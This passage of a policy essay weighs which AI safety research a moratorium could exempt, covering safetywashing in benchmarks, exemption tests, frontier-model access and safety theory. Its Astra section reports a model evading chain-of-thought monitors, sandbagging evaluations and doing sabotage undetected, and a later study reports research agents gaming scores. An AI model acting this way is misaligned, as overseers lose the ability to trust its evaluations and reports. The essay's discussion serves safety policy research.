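| Resists prompts that another AI writes to get round its refusals | TAP attacks | −0.428 |
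| Does not just repeat the answer that the user prefers | Sycophancy | −0.668 |
| Lacks knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −0.875 |

About half the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The results also make it harder to define an exemption by listing subjects. ETHICS and the sycophancy benchmark both belong to machine ethics, but more capable models did better on one and worse on the other. The figure for MT-Bench fits the history of RLHF. People tend to prefer answers from more capable models, so it is not surprising that training on their preferences also produced a better product.

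Even two measures of the same property can disagree. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that answers with confidence c and is right with probability p, it can be split into two parts:

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term that depends only on accuracy, and lower scores are better. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time gets 0 + 0.09, while a model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time gets 0 + 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the better score. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and calibration as measured by the Brier score, but only 0.201 when they used a measure without the second term. If a company could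 choose which measure to report, it could present an ordinary gain in accuracy as a gain in safety.

A high correlation with capability means that, among the models tested, the more capable ones usually got better safety results. A developer can therefore expect to improve its result by training a bigger model, and presenting that improvement as progress on safety is called "safetywashing". There may still be ways to improve the result without making a model more capable. Somebody might find a way to stop one model from repeating misconceptions without making it any better at mathematics, and a comparison of 26 different models would not reveal this. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because a benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation close to zero.

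Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow, and to worry less about those that will probably disappear. This advice makes sense while companies keep training larger models, but much less during a moratorium. If larger models would have been more truthful but nobody may build them, researchers have more reason to work on the truthfulness of the models they already have.

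### What later studies changed

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They also found that results on several kinds of safety benchmark, including ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. The pattern was similar for models from before and after October 2024, so it was not limited to the older models that Ren and colleagues had used.

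But they also found that two benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if both used an AI judge to mark free-form answers, and this predicted the similarity better than whether the benchmarks were supposed to measure the same thing. Some of the correlations that Ren and colleagues found could therefore come from the format of the tests, since ETHICS and TruthfulQA have fixed correct answers, as do most capability tests. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because MT-Bench uses an AI judge and still had a high correlation.

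How closely a safety benchmark tracks capability also depends on which models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and says which are unsafe. Among the first nine models they tested, the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated at 0.85 with its MMLU score. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. A regulator relying on the first nine would have concluded that the two scores measured almost the same thing.

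*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Across ten models and ten languages, attackers succeeded less often where a model scored higher on a knowledge test (correlation −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed each model's and each language's average. Differences between the models or languages other than knowledge seem to have produced most of the original correlation.

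A regulator also cannot sum up a model's safety in one number and compare it with the capability score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports results for 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation, and three explained 77%. One of the three, strictness in refusing requests, was almost unrelated to the one behind TruthfulQA scores.

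### Turning the measurement into a rule

Ren and colleagues were testing benchmarks, but an official has to judge projects and would do better to compare the same model before and after the researcher's work. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar check for benchmarks, which is to change a model's personality traits and see whether its safety score moves while its MMLU score stays the same. Ren and colleagues mention the practice of holding the model constant, but they think such norms are weak because researchers ignore them. A law could require the comparison.

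For example, a researcher with a method for reducing deception could apply it to one copy of a model and give another copy the same amount of ordinary training. If the first copy then did noticeably better on capability tests, the official would refuse permission to continue. This would catch capability gains even if the researcher hadn't intended them. But somebody would have to run a small version of the experiment before anyone knew whether it was allowed.

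This comparison would have missed much of the leakage in both documented cases. The study of induction heads explained how models worked without improving any of them, and the gain came when other people built H3. Much of RLHF's effect may have come from attracting money and attention to AI, which capability tests don't measure.

Applicants could also cheat by training a model to do badly on the capability tests, or by choosing tests that don't show the improvement. Safety measures are no harder to game. R-Judge's headline measure is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model finds with how often it is right when it calls a record unsafe. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that calls every record unsafe scores 2π/(1 + π). On R-Judge π is 0.527, so this useless model would score 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that it would beat five of the 21 real models.

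### Six projects under the four tests

Suppose the purpose test allows any project that mainly aims to make AI safer, and the list of subjects contains interpretability, control, alignment and dangerous-capability evaluation. The activity test lets people run existing models but not change their weights or train new ones. The measured-effect test allows a project if it makes no model more capable than the same computation would otherwise have made it. The table shows how each project would fare under these rules.

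| Project | Purpose | Subject | Activity | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a circuit (a group of connected parts that does one job) in an open model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training a less deceptive model | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Depends on the result |
| Detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal activations | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if the small detector does not count as a model | Allowed |
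| A data-efficient training method proposed for safety | Allowed, if officials believe the applicant | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A dangerous-capability evaluation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless the evaluators retrain the model | Allowed, unless retraining makes the model more capable |
| An AI system that does alignment research | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with a frozen model | Allowed with a frozen model; probably forbidden with a newly trained one |

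The purpose test would exempt all six, so it would mainly exclude people who admit to having another purpose. The data-efficient method shows the problem most clearly. Its inventor may sincerely want to teach models honesty from fewer examples, but the same method could probably teach them programming from fewer examples too. Officials would also have to measure more than the final capability score. Otherwise, the inventor could stop training early to keep the score from rising, and officials would not notice that the model had needed half as much data.

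The activity test is too strict in the case of the less deceptive model. A researcher could make a model more honest without making it better at anything else, and only the measured-effect test would let her try to prove it. TruthfulQA would be poor evidence that she had succeeded, because more capable models score higher on it anyway.

Retraining is also a problem for dangerous-capability evaluations. If evaluators retrain a model to see what a criminal could make it do, and the retraining works, they have produced a more capable model, which the measured-effect test forbids. The rule would have to let them make such a copy as long as they kept it secure and deleted it afterwards.

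Detecting misbehaviour looks safe under every test as long as the detector only raises an alarm. If a developer used the alarm to train a coding model not to cheat, the project would become much more like the example of the less deceptive model, and an official would need to review it again.

All four tests would also allow explaining a circuit and much of the work on induction heads. To prevent another H3, a regulator would have to control who sees the results. In the 2023 debate, Nate Soares of MIRI favoured a large interpretability community that shares its findings only among its members and promises not to use them to improve capabilities. Another participant objected that interpretability tools get better when thousands of people use and repair them, so secrecy would slow the field down.

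An AI system that does alignment research is the hardest case to judge. If it runs on a frozen model, nobody trains anything and no capability score changes, so it could pass every test. But a system that can plan experiments and write training code for alignment researchers can probably do the same for capability researchers. Approving the project once would not be enough, because someone could later give the system a different task.

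## Whether safety research can progress without new frontier models

A rule that confined researchers to frozen models would be fairly easy to enforce, and it would let most interpretability and control research continue. The main argument for a broader exemption is that if the danger comes from more capable systems, safety researchers need to study those systems because they will not learn enough from frozen models.

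### Belrose's argument and the replies

In the 2023 debate over a pause, Nora Belrose argued that alignment research depends on feedback. Researchers try a method, see how the model misbehaves, and improve the method. Hardly anyone gets a complex system right the first time, so she expected research to suffer if people could not test their ideas on realistic models. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models, and she thought developers could already align GPT-4 quite well.

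She also pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they mostly worked on theory and toy examples. Belrose thinks this work achieved very little and left the field with misleading ideas. According to Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Filan, another participant, objected that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had got some things right in his book *Superintelligence*, and had even described something like the direction of modern alignment research.

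The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker now than it was in 2023, because researchers would start a moratorium today with several very capable models to experiment on. But the longer the moratorium lasted, the less those models might resemble the ones that came next. Belrose noted that the computing power a given sum could buy had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same sum could buy 16 times as much after ten years, unless the moratorium also slowed progress in chips. The first models developers trained afterwards could be far more capable than any that safety researchers had studied.

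Some supporters of a moratorium reply that researchers could easily spend a decade on the models that already exist. They also dispute that GPT-4's good behaviour showed much. According to Astral Codex Ten, several participants in the debate worried that a model could learn to say nice things to the people who have power over it while having different goals. If so, researchers still have to find out whether existing models are aligned or only appear to be.

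Another reply is that more capable models are themselves the danger. Testing a safety method on a more capable model requires building that model before anyone knows that the method works. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Anyone who stole Astra could therefore do a lot of damage, even though safety researchers can also learn a lot from it.

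### When to pause, and for how long

Supporters of a surgical pause accept Belrose's point about advanced models and try to time the pause accordingly. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten explains that its length would depend on the lead over less careful competitors. If Western companies were about to build dangerous AI and China was two years behind, the companies could pause for just under two years and still be ahead. The leading company could even pause alone, but it might misjudge its lead or the danger, so supporters advise it to be very cautious about both.

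A surgical pause would reduce the need to exempt new frontier training, because researchers would already have a model on the verge of being dangerous. Access to that model would be essential, however, because there would be little point in delaying the pause until it existed if the law then stopped researchers from running or fine-tuning it. Waiting six months for a panel to consider an experiment would also use up a quarter of a two-year pause.

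Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, prefers a series of smaller steps to one large pause. At each step, researchers would study the existing models, and developers could build the next one only after showing that doing so was safe enough. This would give safety researchers new frontier models from time to time without an exemption to train them. He thinks this could work within one country, where a regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to its competitors. It would be harder between the United States and China, because each would expect the other's inspectors to copy its methods. Any methods that leaked could also help secret projects catch up.

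Carlsmith doubts that governments could keep up a global halt for decades. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is close to the rate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a frozen frontier after

8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months.

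With a hundredth of the computing power, it would need about four and a half years. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, but researchers still might not get the decade some supporters hope for.

Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the alignment research, despite the risks of relying on them, partly because he considers human researchers too scarce and slow. A moratorium designed to allow this would have to permit access to sufficiently capable models and enough chips to run them in large numbers. Letting a few academics examine a frozen model would not be enough.

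He also gives a rough test of whether further delay is worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Suppose safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks. Then another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. If three years of research cut the risk from 20% to 14%, the delay would easily pass. If the moratorium had stopped that research, the delay would fail unless people had reduced the risk enough in some other way.

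That is a good argument for letting safety research continue, but it doesn't show that the research needs new frontier models. Some people doubt that safety research would help much even with new models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would rather use a moratorium to make humans more intelligent, and leave alignment to them. Carlsmith expects most versions of this plan to take more than a decade, and he thinks giving up on alignment research in the meantime would be a mistake.

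### The monitoring problem in GPT-6 Astra

Astra also provides some of the best recent evidence for Belrose's side. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A developer can have another model read this text and flag, say, a plan to cheat on a test. This monitoring works only if the text reveals what the first model is doing.

OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating there and better at controlling what it wrote. Forkast reports that the measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"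 has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company describing the change as a "substantial decrease".

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and it considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a researcher who had tested monitoring only on Sol would have overestimated how well it would work on the next model.

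It is not clear why monitoring became harder. Greater capability could be the cause, in which case researchers might need a model about as capable as Astra to see the problem. Astra's design could also be the cause. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Forkast links this design to Astra's less legible reasoning. Several of the experts Fortune spoke to were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

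If the design is responsible, researchers could study the problem in much smaller models by training pairs, with and without the loop, and comparing how easy they are to monitor. Training a billion-weight model on 20 billion tokens would take roughly 10²⁰ operations, or somewhat more with the loop. That is about a hundredth of the amount that would need approval under the MIRI draft, although the draft's restrictions on research into new architectures might still prevent the experiment. Models that small might also reason too badly for the comparison to mean much.

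Astra already exists, so if a moratorium began now, researchers could still study its chain of thought for years, provided OpenAI gave them access. If a moratorium had begun a year earlier, Astra would not have been trained and nobody would have discovered its problem, but the discovery would not have mattered until the moratorium ended and developers wanted to train a similar model.

### Ten alignment failures in small models

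*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) suggests that researchers can still learn a great deal from small models. The study used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The misbehaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

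For each failure, a group of AI agents first reviewed the published research. Five more agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, wrote a description of it before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, an Nvidia chip. The agents could not use benchmark questions as training data or copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program then tested the result on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed:

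fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The program scored each method by the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap it closed, which for two benchmarks is the square root of their product. A method that closed 0.64 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.16 on another scored 0.32 overall. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the other. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

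For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's result on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods also helped in nearly all of the more open-ended tests, in which an automated auditor tried to provoke the misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on proposals for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

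This work needed very little training. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a half-hour run uses at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 methods. If every method had used the full half hour, the total would have been about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than a third of the MIRI draft's threshold for requiring approval. This total excludes the computation needed to run the agents, but running a frozen model is not training.

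The results also suggest that researchers still have a good deal to learn from weaker models. When Chen and colleagues tested parts of their system on a model with 2 billion weights, the full version closed only 23% to 29% of the gap on sycophancy.

Whether the methods would work on much larger models is less certain. Chen and colleagues tried the selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements persisted. But going from 2 billion weights to a trillion would take four successive 4.7-fold increases, and they tested only one. They also ran week-long searches on models with 32 and 72 billion weights. The agents reduced all ten failures there too, but they were looking for methods that suited those models, so this does not show that a method found on a small model will work on a large one.

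In a separate experiment, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. This is closer to the problem people would face at the end of a moratorium, when they would have to use older models to align a newer one. But Sonnet and Opus differ by only two points on a capability index (156 and 158), and the gap after several years might be much larger.

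Chen and colleagues studied only failures they could already measure. They did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the methods may have damaged untested abilities. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. Their most important caveat for a moratorium is that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. An agent that works by improving benchmark scores cannot work on these failures.

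### What an interpretability suite costs

Interpretability researchers do not usually change the model they are studying, but they often train other, smaller models to help them understand it. For example, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Both the autoencoders and the models are free to download.

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Any one number may play a part in many unrelated ideas, so the list is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites it as a combination of a few patterns from a much larger dictionary, and researchers hope that each pattern will stand for something recognisable, such as medicine or French. If x is the original list, f(x) says how strongly each pattern is present, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from those patterns, training tries to minimise

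‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of patterns in use).

The first term penalises mistakes in rebuilding the list, and the second penalises using too many patterns. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, say that the suite took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that is

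6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

and 20% of this is about 6 × 10²². A second estimate gives almost the same answer. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the cost at about 15% of the computation used to train the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights. That model learned from about 8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and 15% of this is again about 6 × 10²².

The suite's compute was therefore about six times the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10²², but only about a sixteenth of its ceiling of 10²⁴. If officials treated the suite as one project, Google DeepMind would need approval and would have to use methods on the whitelist.

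But the suite is a collection of more than 2,000 separate autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the computation needed to train one with about 131,000 patterns. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds, at 50.8% of their maximum speed. At that rate, they would have taken about a day to process 8 billion tokens, performing about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The widest autoencoders have eight times as many patterns and used twice as many tokens, so they would have taken about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, still well below 10²². If officials counted each autoencoder separately, none would need approval.

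A drafter should therefore say how to count tools like these. Counting each separately would be reasonable, because a thousand autoencoders, unlike a thousand parts of one large training run, do not combine into a powerful language model.

More ambitious tools could need much more computation. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) built tools to follow a model's reasoning across several layers. With the simplest approach, doubling the number of layers a tool covers quadruples the computation. They reduced this to about double, but still trained their most comprehensive tool of this kind only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion weights.

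Storage is also an obstacle. Google DeepMind stored about 20 pebibytes of data to make the first Gemma Scope suite, roughly a million copies of English Wikipedia, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes for the second. Few universities could build such suites even if the law allowed it, but they can use the results. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) still uses the smallest Gemma 2 model and the original Gemma Scope, both more than two years old. Some of its main experiments used only about 50 million training tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion for each autoencoder in Gemma Scope.

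Researchers still have plenty to do with these models. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not agreed on a reliable way to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder, and McDougall and colleagues said the same a year later. McDougall and colleagues also listed many open questions to study with Gemma 3, including how jailbreaks work and what happens inside a model when its chain of thought is misleading. However, they chose Gemma 3 partly because it was more advanced than Gemma 2, and they hoped to study more complex and potentially harmful behaviour.

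### Which research needs which models

The evidence supports different rules for different kinds of research:

| What researchers need | What they could do with it | What they could not find out |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to run a frozen model and train small tools to study it | Explain circuits; train sparse autoencoders; test monitors on Astra's chain of thought | Whether a change in training would fix the problems they find |
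| Modest further training | Reduce known failures, as Chen and colleagues did; train a hidden habit into a model and look for it | Whether the fix would work on a much more capable model |
| A new frontier model | Test old methods on new capabilities; look for failures that weaker models do not have | Whether the methods would work on the model after that |

Most of the experiments described here needed only a frozen model or modest further training. A moratorium that allowed both would preserve most of the work that Belrose feared losing, at least for the first few years. Access to frozen models alone would not be enough, because Chen and colleagues' experiments required changing a model's weights.

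New frontier models matter most near the end of a moratorium, when officials have to decide whether existing methods will work on the next generation. Researchers can prepare for that decision without training new frontier models. They could develop a method using only models from before 2026, then test it once on Astra. They could also train a series of increasingly large models and see whether the method became less effective as size increased. Under the MIRI draft, the largest could have 100 billion weights and be trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens, if officials approved the run.

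These tests could show that a method is unreliable before anyone uses it on a more dangerous model, but a method that passed might still fail later. Monitoring became less reliable between Sol and Astra, two successive models from the same company, and a moratorium could leave a much larger gap between the last model researchers had studied and the first one built once it ended.

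## What a pause on safety-relevant theory would put at risk

Safety-relevant theory needs so little computing power that only a ban on research itself would stop most of it. A ban like Article VIII of the MIRI draft could also stop theorists from publishing and teaching. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on what the theorists might find and who else could use it.

### Singular learning theory

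A neural network can usually produce the same behaviour with many different settings of its weights. Singular learning theory, which builds on the work of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, uses this fact to measure how complex a trained network is. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Suppose that training has brought the loss (the measure of the model's errors) to a minimum. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum, then as ε gets smaller, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to

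ε^λ.

If a model has only two weights, u and v, and its loss is u² + v², both weights matter. The settings with loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss is instead (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the model's behaviour. The settings with loss below ε then form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A lower λ means that the data constrain the weights less, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

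Safety researchers hope to track this quantity during training and notice when a model is acquiring a new mechanism, even if nobody has thought to test for it. *Patterning* (2026) uses the theory to relate a model's training data to its internal structure, which might eventually help developers choose data that produces the structure they want.

The evidence so far is mixed. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how a model with a billion weights learned to match brackets. They found the components responsible by intervening on them, then measured how steeply the loss rose around the weights of all 144 components at 154 points in training. When the steepness changed for a component, its effect on the task tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation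 came from a trend across the whole model, so a researcher could not reliably use the measure to identify which component had learned something.

Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard method of estimating λ. The method is meant to explore weights close to their trained values, but in this model it moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they restricted the method enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the starting assumptions. Other teams have already applied related methods to models with up to 9 billion weights.

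Some claims for the field go well beyond this evidence. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the study of how models develop an "essential tool" for checking that alignment will last. It notes that a model can gain the ability to learn from its prompt and lose it later in training, and infers that alignment that relies on such an ability could disappear too. The worry is reasonable, but it is still a conjecture.

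If a moratorium exempts this research, researchers will need access to snapshots saved during training as well as finished models. Ji and colleagues needed such snapshots, which the model's developers had released, but many companies do not release theirs.

### The Alignment Research Center's explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, wants to calculate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen. Ordinary testing is bad at this because a million random tests will probably miss a failure that occurs on one input in a billion.

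ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions are all true, and each is true one time in a million. If researchers understand the model well enough to know that the conditions are independent, they can multiply:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ to observe the catastrophe directly. Real networks are much more complicated, so ARC expects a full explanation of one to be perhaps as long as the network itself and no easier for a person to read. An algorithm would therefore read the explanation instead. ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation, such an algorithm can always estimate a network's average output at least as well as random sampling can with the same computation.

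There is now some evidence for this in very simple networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with the distribution of a network's inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. For a network with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. If n is large and ε is small enough, their best method takes time proportional to n/ε².

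With 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,700 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error of less than 30%.

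However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. *Low probability estimation* reports ARC's earlier attempt to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models, in which sophisticated methods that ignored the models' internals did better than methods that used them. In ARC's 2026 overview of its plan, the author says ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but he cannot say how this would work and doubts that any of his colleagues can.

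*Returning to ARC*, by ARC's executive director, puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals at about 10%, and the chance that finding explanations will prove tractable below 50%. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a defender of the plan replies that similar doubts would apply to ordinary training, which can find the general rule for falling fruit even though a network has too few weights to memorise every separate fact about it.

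The 10% estimate assumes that ARC has to succeed before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. A moratorium would remove most of that time pressure, so ARC's chances should improve if its research could continue. The research would eventually need more chips, though, because ARC expects to watch networks during training, and finding an explanation might take as much computation as the training itself. ARC's researchers also rely heavily on AI assistance, so restrictions on using existing models could slow their mathematics.

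### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the study of what it means for a system to reason, have goals and act in the world. Simple theories treat an agent as separate from its surroundings, like a chess player looking at a board. A real AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world, cannot hold a complete model of that world, and may have to reason about itself. MIRI published its first research agenda on such problems in 2014.

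In *2018 update*, Nate Soares (2018) describes the aim of such theory as "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His main example is logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much here, because it assumes that the reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of what it believes. Soares says machine learning researchers do not use logical induction and were never meant to, so an official looking for an immediate effect on safety or capability would not find one.

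Safety-relevant theory has lost much of its best-known institutional support. Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025 that MIRI had shifted its focus from technical research to policy and communications, starting in mid-2023. But the theoretical questions remain open. In its overview, ARC calls the question of what an AI should be aligned to the most neglected part of its plan. One difficulty is distinguishing an AI that improves the world from one that only persuades its user that the world is better.

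### How strong the evidence for each risk is

The most serious risk of banning this theory is that the moratorium's exit condition would take longer to meet or never be met. If the condition is a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, somebody has to explain why results from weaker systems should apply to superintelligence. Theory could plausibly provide that explanation, especially for failures too rare to observe. But nobody has shown that theory is necessary, and none of the three programmes has yet made a frontier model safer.

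Soares expects some insights in alignment to be impossible until earlier ones have matured. If he is right, hiring twice as many theorists after a ten-year ban would not make up for the lost time. This is an informed guess based on examples from the history of science, such as the decades of work that turned Michael Faraday's intuitions about electromagnetism into James Clerk Maxwell's equations.

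There is better evidence that a ban would damage the field itself, because the field is small. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full-time on approaches like ARC's. If five of them took other jobs, the field could lose half its people or more. MIRI also found suitable people hard to recruit, and Soares recalls that it once depended on an unusual kind of mathematician. A ban on teaching would prevent the remaining experts from training successors. No one knows how many of those who left would return after a long ban.

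Researchers who publish openly would also be more likely to comply than those who work in secret. A secret theory group does not need a data centre that inspectors could find, and it can be ahead of everyone else, as happened in cryptography. Mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, several years before academics published them, and the British government did not reveal this until 1997. There is no comparable evidence of secret AI theory, but a ban would make such work harder to notice because outsiders would have no published research to compare it with.

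Finally, capability research could resume after the moratorium with no better theory to guide it. Soares argues that people can build very capable AI without understanding it, much as evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of minds. If he is right, a ban on theory would delay safety more than capability. This conclusion depends on his view that safety requires a deeper understanding than developers have now. Someone who thinks experiments and good monitoring will be enough has much less reason to worry about such a ban.

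### How theory can improve capabilities

The opposing case is that one good idea could undo much of a moratorium. Scher and colleagues' main example is the transformer, and they take their 7.2-fold estimate of its effect from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. A similar advance would let a training run at the MIRI draft's ceiling match one that takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, which is more than OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps partly because officials might get little warning, whereas steady progress would give officials time to see the thresholds becoming outdated and lower them.

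A limit on computation would not have stopped the development of the transformer. Its inventors reported in 2017 that training their larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a four-hundredth of the amount that would need approval under the MIRI draft. The transformer is good evidence that ideas matter, but it is weak evidence for a ban on theory because its inventors were engineers building translation systems.

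A better example is muP, short for maximal update parametrisation. Developers choose a learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. The best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, and trying many rates on the large model is expensive. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used a theory of infinitely wide networks to work out how the starting weights and learning rates should change with a model's width. With a common training algorithm, a model eight times as wide would use an eighth of the learning rate in its hidden layers. With these adjustments, the best settings stay almost the same as the model grows, so developers can find them on a small model.

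In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as the pre-training. This gain is much smaller than the transformer's, but it came directly from mathematics that could have looked harmless. An official might have struggled to tell the early theory from Wu and colleagues' work, which also concerns very wide networks.

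Wu and colleagues want to teach models to avoid disasters that might never appear in the training data. They say their methods could also greatly improve training efficiency when rare events account for most of the loss. So far, their method has been slightly less efficient than ordinary training at teaching a small network to imitate another. If it improves, a developer could use it for any goal that depends on rare events. Christiano is one of the paper's senior authors, and his work on RLHF also began as alignment research.

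Singular learning theory has a similar overlap with capability research. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes singular learning theorists as seeking the same thing as other theorists of deep learning, a fundamental mechanics of how networks learn. If they find one, safety researchers could use it to predict when a dangerous ability is about to form, but developers could also use it to make useful abilities form sooner.

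A government cannot make people forget a theorem, even though it can seize chips and order a company to delete a model. That is a good reason to consider the consequences before publishing a theorem, but a weaker reason to forbid a researcher from trying to prove it, unless officials think she will leak it or use it herself.

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

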